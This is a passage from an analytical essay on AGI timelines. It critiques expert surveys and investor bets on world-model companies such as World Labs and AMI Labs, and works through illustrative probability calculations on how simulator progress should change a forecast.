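Well-known people are a poor sample of opinion, and founders of world-model companies are an especially poor one. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) begins with Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who began to feel he was hitting a dead end in his eighth year of studying language models. Researchers who never had that feeling are less likely to leave and start a company. Founders will therefore widely support premise 2 in interviews, whether or not it is true.

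The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed a broader group for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about "current AI approaches", though people often cite the result as evidence against language models. Some respondents may have had only chatbots trained on text in mind, while others may have included reinforcement learning and video generators. Genie was already a current approach in 2025, so respondents who doubted scaling may have doubted bigger simulators too. The answers also predate the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores.

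The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026 about when AGI might arrive, and published the answers that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert put AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good record of predicting events) in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which respondents gave a median probability of 80%.

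The condition makes AGI look nearer than the respondents think it is. Someone who held both median views would give AGI a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of arriving by 2050. That chance would pass 50% later, when the conditional probability reached 62.5%. The definition was also strict, requiring a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Hassabis's estimate of two or three years and the panel's 2050 therefore don't refer to exactly the same event, though the difference in definition surely can't explain a gap of two decades.

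Small changes in a question's wording can affect forecasts as much as the choice of experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts and elsewhere, reported an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question asked about every occupation instead, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and produced a number for whichever question they were asked.

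Survey answers can also be much older than the survey's publication date. AI Impacts published another survey in September 2026, but the respondents had answered it in December 2024, the month DeepMind announced Genie 2. Their answers predate Genie 3, Dreamer 4's collection of diamonds in Minecraft, V-JEPA 2's control of a robot arm, and all of the robots that practised in generated video.

None of these questions mentions world models. A researcher who expects AGI in 2050 because simulators will take 20 years gives the same answer as one who thinks simulators are irrelevant and memory will take 20 years. A survey could separate them by asking for the chance of AGI by 2035 if robots trained mainly in generated worlds can work in unfamiliar kitchens by 2029, and the chance if they can't. The two answers should differ greatly for someone who accepts all five premises and less for someone who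 rejects premise 5. Bricken might give nearly the same answer to both.

### What investors have bought

Investors have been less hesitant than the survey respondents. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in a single round. World Labs, which investors valued at $1 billion within months of its founding, had raised $1.23 billion by February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs* (2026). On 28 September 2026 the chipmaker AMD, already an investor, agreed to buy the company for about $8.2 billion in shares.

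That purchase is now complete. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) confirms that Li is now AMD's chief scientist, reporting directly to its chief executive, Lisa Su. Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026) cites a report that the deal closed on 13 November and that the new shares were worth about $8.0 billion at that day's price. AMD has not explained the difference. It may only reflect a dip in the share price, because the agreement set the number of shares using the average price over ten trading days.

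A price of $8 billion shows that AMD expects something valuable, but not necessarily AGI. AMD's *Investing in World Labs* (2026) explains why its investment arm took an earlier stake in the company. It argues that the hard part of AI is now understanding and navigating space rather than generating words and pixels, and that this ability will lead to interactive 3D creation, robots and large-scale simulation. AMD could be right about all of that even if premise 5 is false.

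AMD also has a motive that has little to do with intelligence. It wants to know what the next generation of models will require from the processors it sells. The analyst Patrick Moorhead, quoted in Financial Express' *‘Godmother of AI’ is now AMD’s chief scientist* (2026), calls the deal "a talent and model-insight buy, not a revenue play". Nvidia, AMD's main rival, already offers its own world models. AMD could sell chips to thousands of companies training simulators even if those simulators never lead to AGI.

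A buyer could also pay this price while believing that world models will probably fail. Ignoring the wait for a return, a company that gives a venture a 10% chance of being worth $100 billion, and otherwise nothing, can justify paying up to $10 billion for it. AMD issued shares equal to about 0.9% of those already in circulation, so it could absorb the loss if the venture failed.

In IT-Online's *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute* (2026), Li says that joining AMD will give her team the resources and engineering depth to speed up its research. World Labs also reports that Atlas improves with more computing power during training and expects this to continue. Both statements fit the view that spatial models mainly lack scale, though LeCun would dispute that view. The team has since made its work easier to check with a real-time version of Atlas, which World Labs' *Research & Insights*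 lists on 5 November, and a general release with tools for outside developers, listed on 12 November.

Outsiders have less information about AMI Labs. The company says on its website that real intelligence "does not start in language. It starts in the world", and promises open publications and open-source software. It lists industrial control, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare among its intended uses. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said in September that the company was still researching and building and was not discussing products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

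LeCun has co-written several papers in 2026 on the method the company favours. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes the small planner that failed when its background changed colour, and Klindt and colleagues proved under what conditions a latent state matches the world. Not all of this work is the company's. Klindt, for example, credits computers at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and a grant from the US National Institutes of Health. The published work sets out a clear idea, and V-JEPA 2, from LeCun's time at Meta, can control a robot arm to move cups. None of this work has produced a system with anything like general competence, so investors are betting the billion dollars more on LeCun's judgement than on a result.

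### How simulator progress should move a forecast

To see how much a better simulator should change a forecast, suppose AGI by 2035 requires three hurdles to fall: a simulator that gives agents physical competence, continual learning, and a reliable way of scoring open-ended work. The chances below are purely illustrative. If the hurdles are independent and have chances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the chance that all three fall in time is

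0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10

If impressive results with simulators raise the first chance to 0.7, the joint chance becomes 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.175. This is 75% higher than before, but AGI by 2035 remains unlikely. Even a perfect simulator, which would raise the first chance to 1, would bring the joint chance to only 0.25.

The same results mean something else to people who count the hurdles differently.

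| View of the simulator | Chance of AGI by 2035 before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| One of three hurdles | 10% | 17.5% |
| Unnecessary, leaving the other two | 25% | 25% |
| The only hurdle | 40% | 70% |

Three people can therefore agree completely about how good a simulator is and still change their forecasts by 7.5, 0 and 30 points. They disagree about premises 2 and 5, so arguing about picture quality won't bring their forecasts closer.

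Most people are unsure which view is right, and they can average all three. If someone gives the first view a weight of 0.5, the second 0.3 and the third 0.2, their average rises from 20.5% to about 30%. Most of that increase comes from the third view, although it has the smallest weight. Someone who is very excited about simulators may simply be giving more weight to the idea that nothing else is missing.

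### How strong the news has to be

Raising the probability that a hurdle will be overcome by 2035 from 0.4 to 0.7 is a large change. The odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rise from 2/3 to 7/3, a factor of 3.5. A result justifies this only if it is 3.5 times as likely when the hurdle will be overcome by 2035 as when it won't.

Sharper video rarely meets that standard, because companies would probably release better-looking worlds for games and films whether or not the hurdle will be overcome. If the chance of such a release is 0.9 when the hurdle will be overcome and 0.8 when it won't, the release should raise the chance of overcoming it from 0.4 to only about 0.43, and the joint chance from 10% to 10.7%. A robot that worked reliably in unfamiliar kitchens after practising only in generated worlds would be stronger evidence. If the chance of that result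 is 0.35 when the hurdle will be overcome and 0.1 when it won't, the result would justify the move to 0.7. The robots that improved after practising in generated video provide evidence of intermediate strength, because they worked on short tasks at familiar tables.

### When the hurdles are not independent

The assumption of independence is doubtful, since the hurdles share causes. Cheaper computing power, more researchers and AI systems that help with research would all make progress faster everywhere. Suppose the years to 2035 are equally likely to be fast or slow for AI research, with chances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 in the fast case and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 in the slow one. Each hurdle has the same average chance as before. But the chance that all three fall is now

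0.5 × (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.226

which is more than twice the earlier 10%.

Because the hurdles share a cause, progress on one is also evidence about the others. If the simulator hurdle is cleared, the chance that these are fast years rises from 50% to 87.5%, because success was seven times as likely in fast years. The chance that the other two hurdles will be cleared by 2035 then rises from 34% to about 57%. Someone who thinks the simulator is unnecessary should make this second change too, because a breakthrough in simulators would still be evidence of fast progress, even if it didn't cause any. The inference fails if the breakthrough came from a trick that works only for video.

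Work on one hurdle can also take resources from the others. If success with simulators drew researchers and computing power away from memory and scoring, and cut the chance of solving each to 0.4, the chance of solving all three would be 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 11.2%, hardly better than at the start. LeCun makes a similar complaint about language models when he describes companies as stuck in one trench.

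The number of hurdles depends partly on how they are described. Sutton would probably merge the simulator with continual learning, and if the pair had a chance of 0.4, the total would be 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% instead of 10%. A sceptic could instead list ten hurdles, give each a seemingly generous chance of 0.8, and arrive at 11%. Splitting one problem into several and treating the pieces as independent makes AGI look further away without any new evidence. The opposite mistake is to leave out hurdles that nobody has found yet. Many people thought self-driving cars were nearly finished before engineers had met all the rare situations that delayed them.
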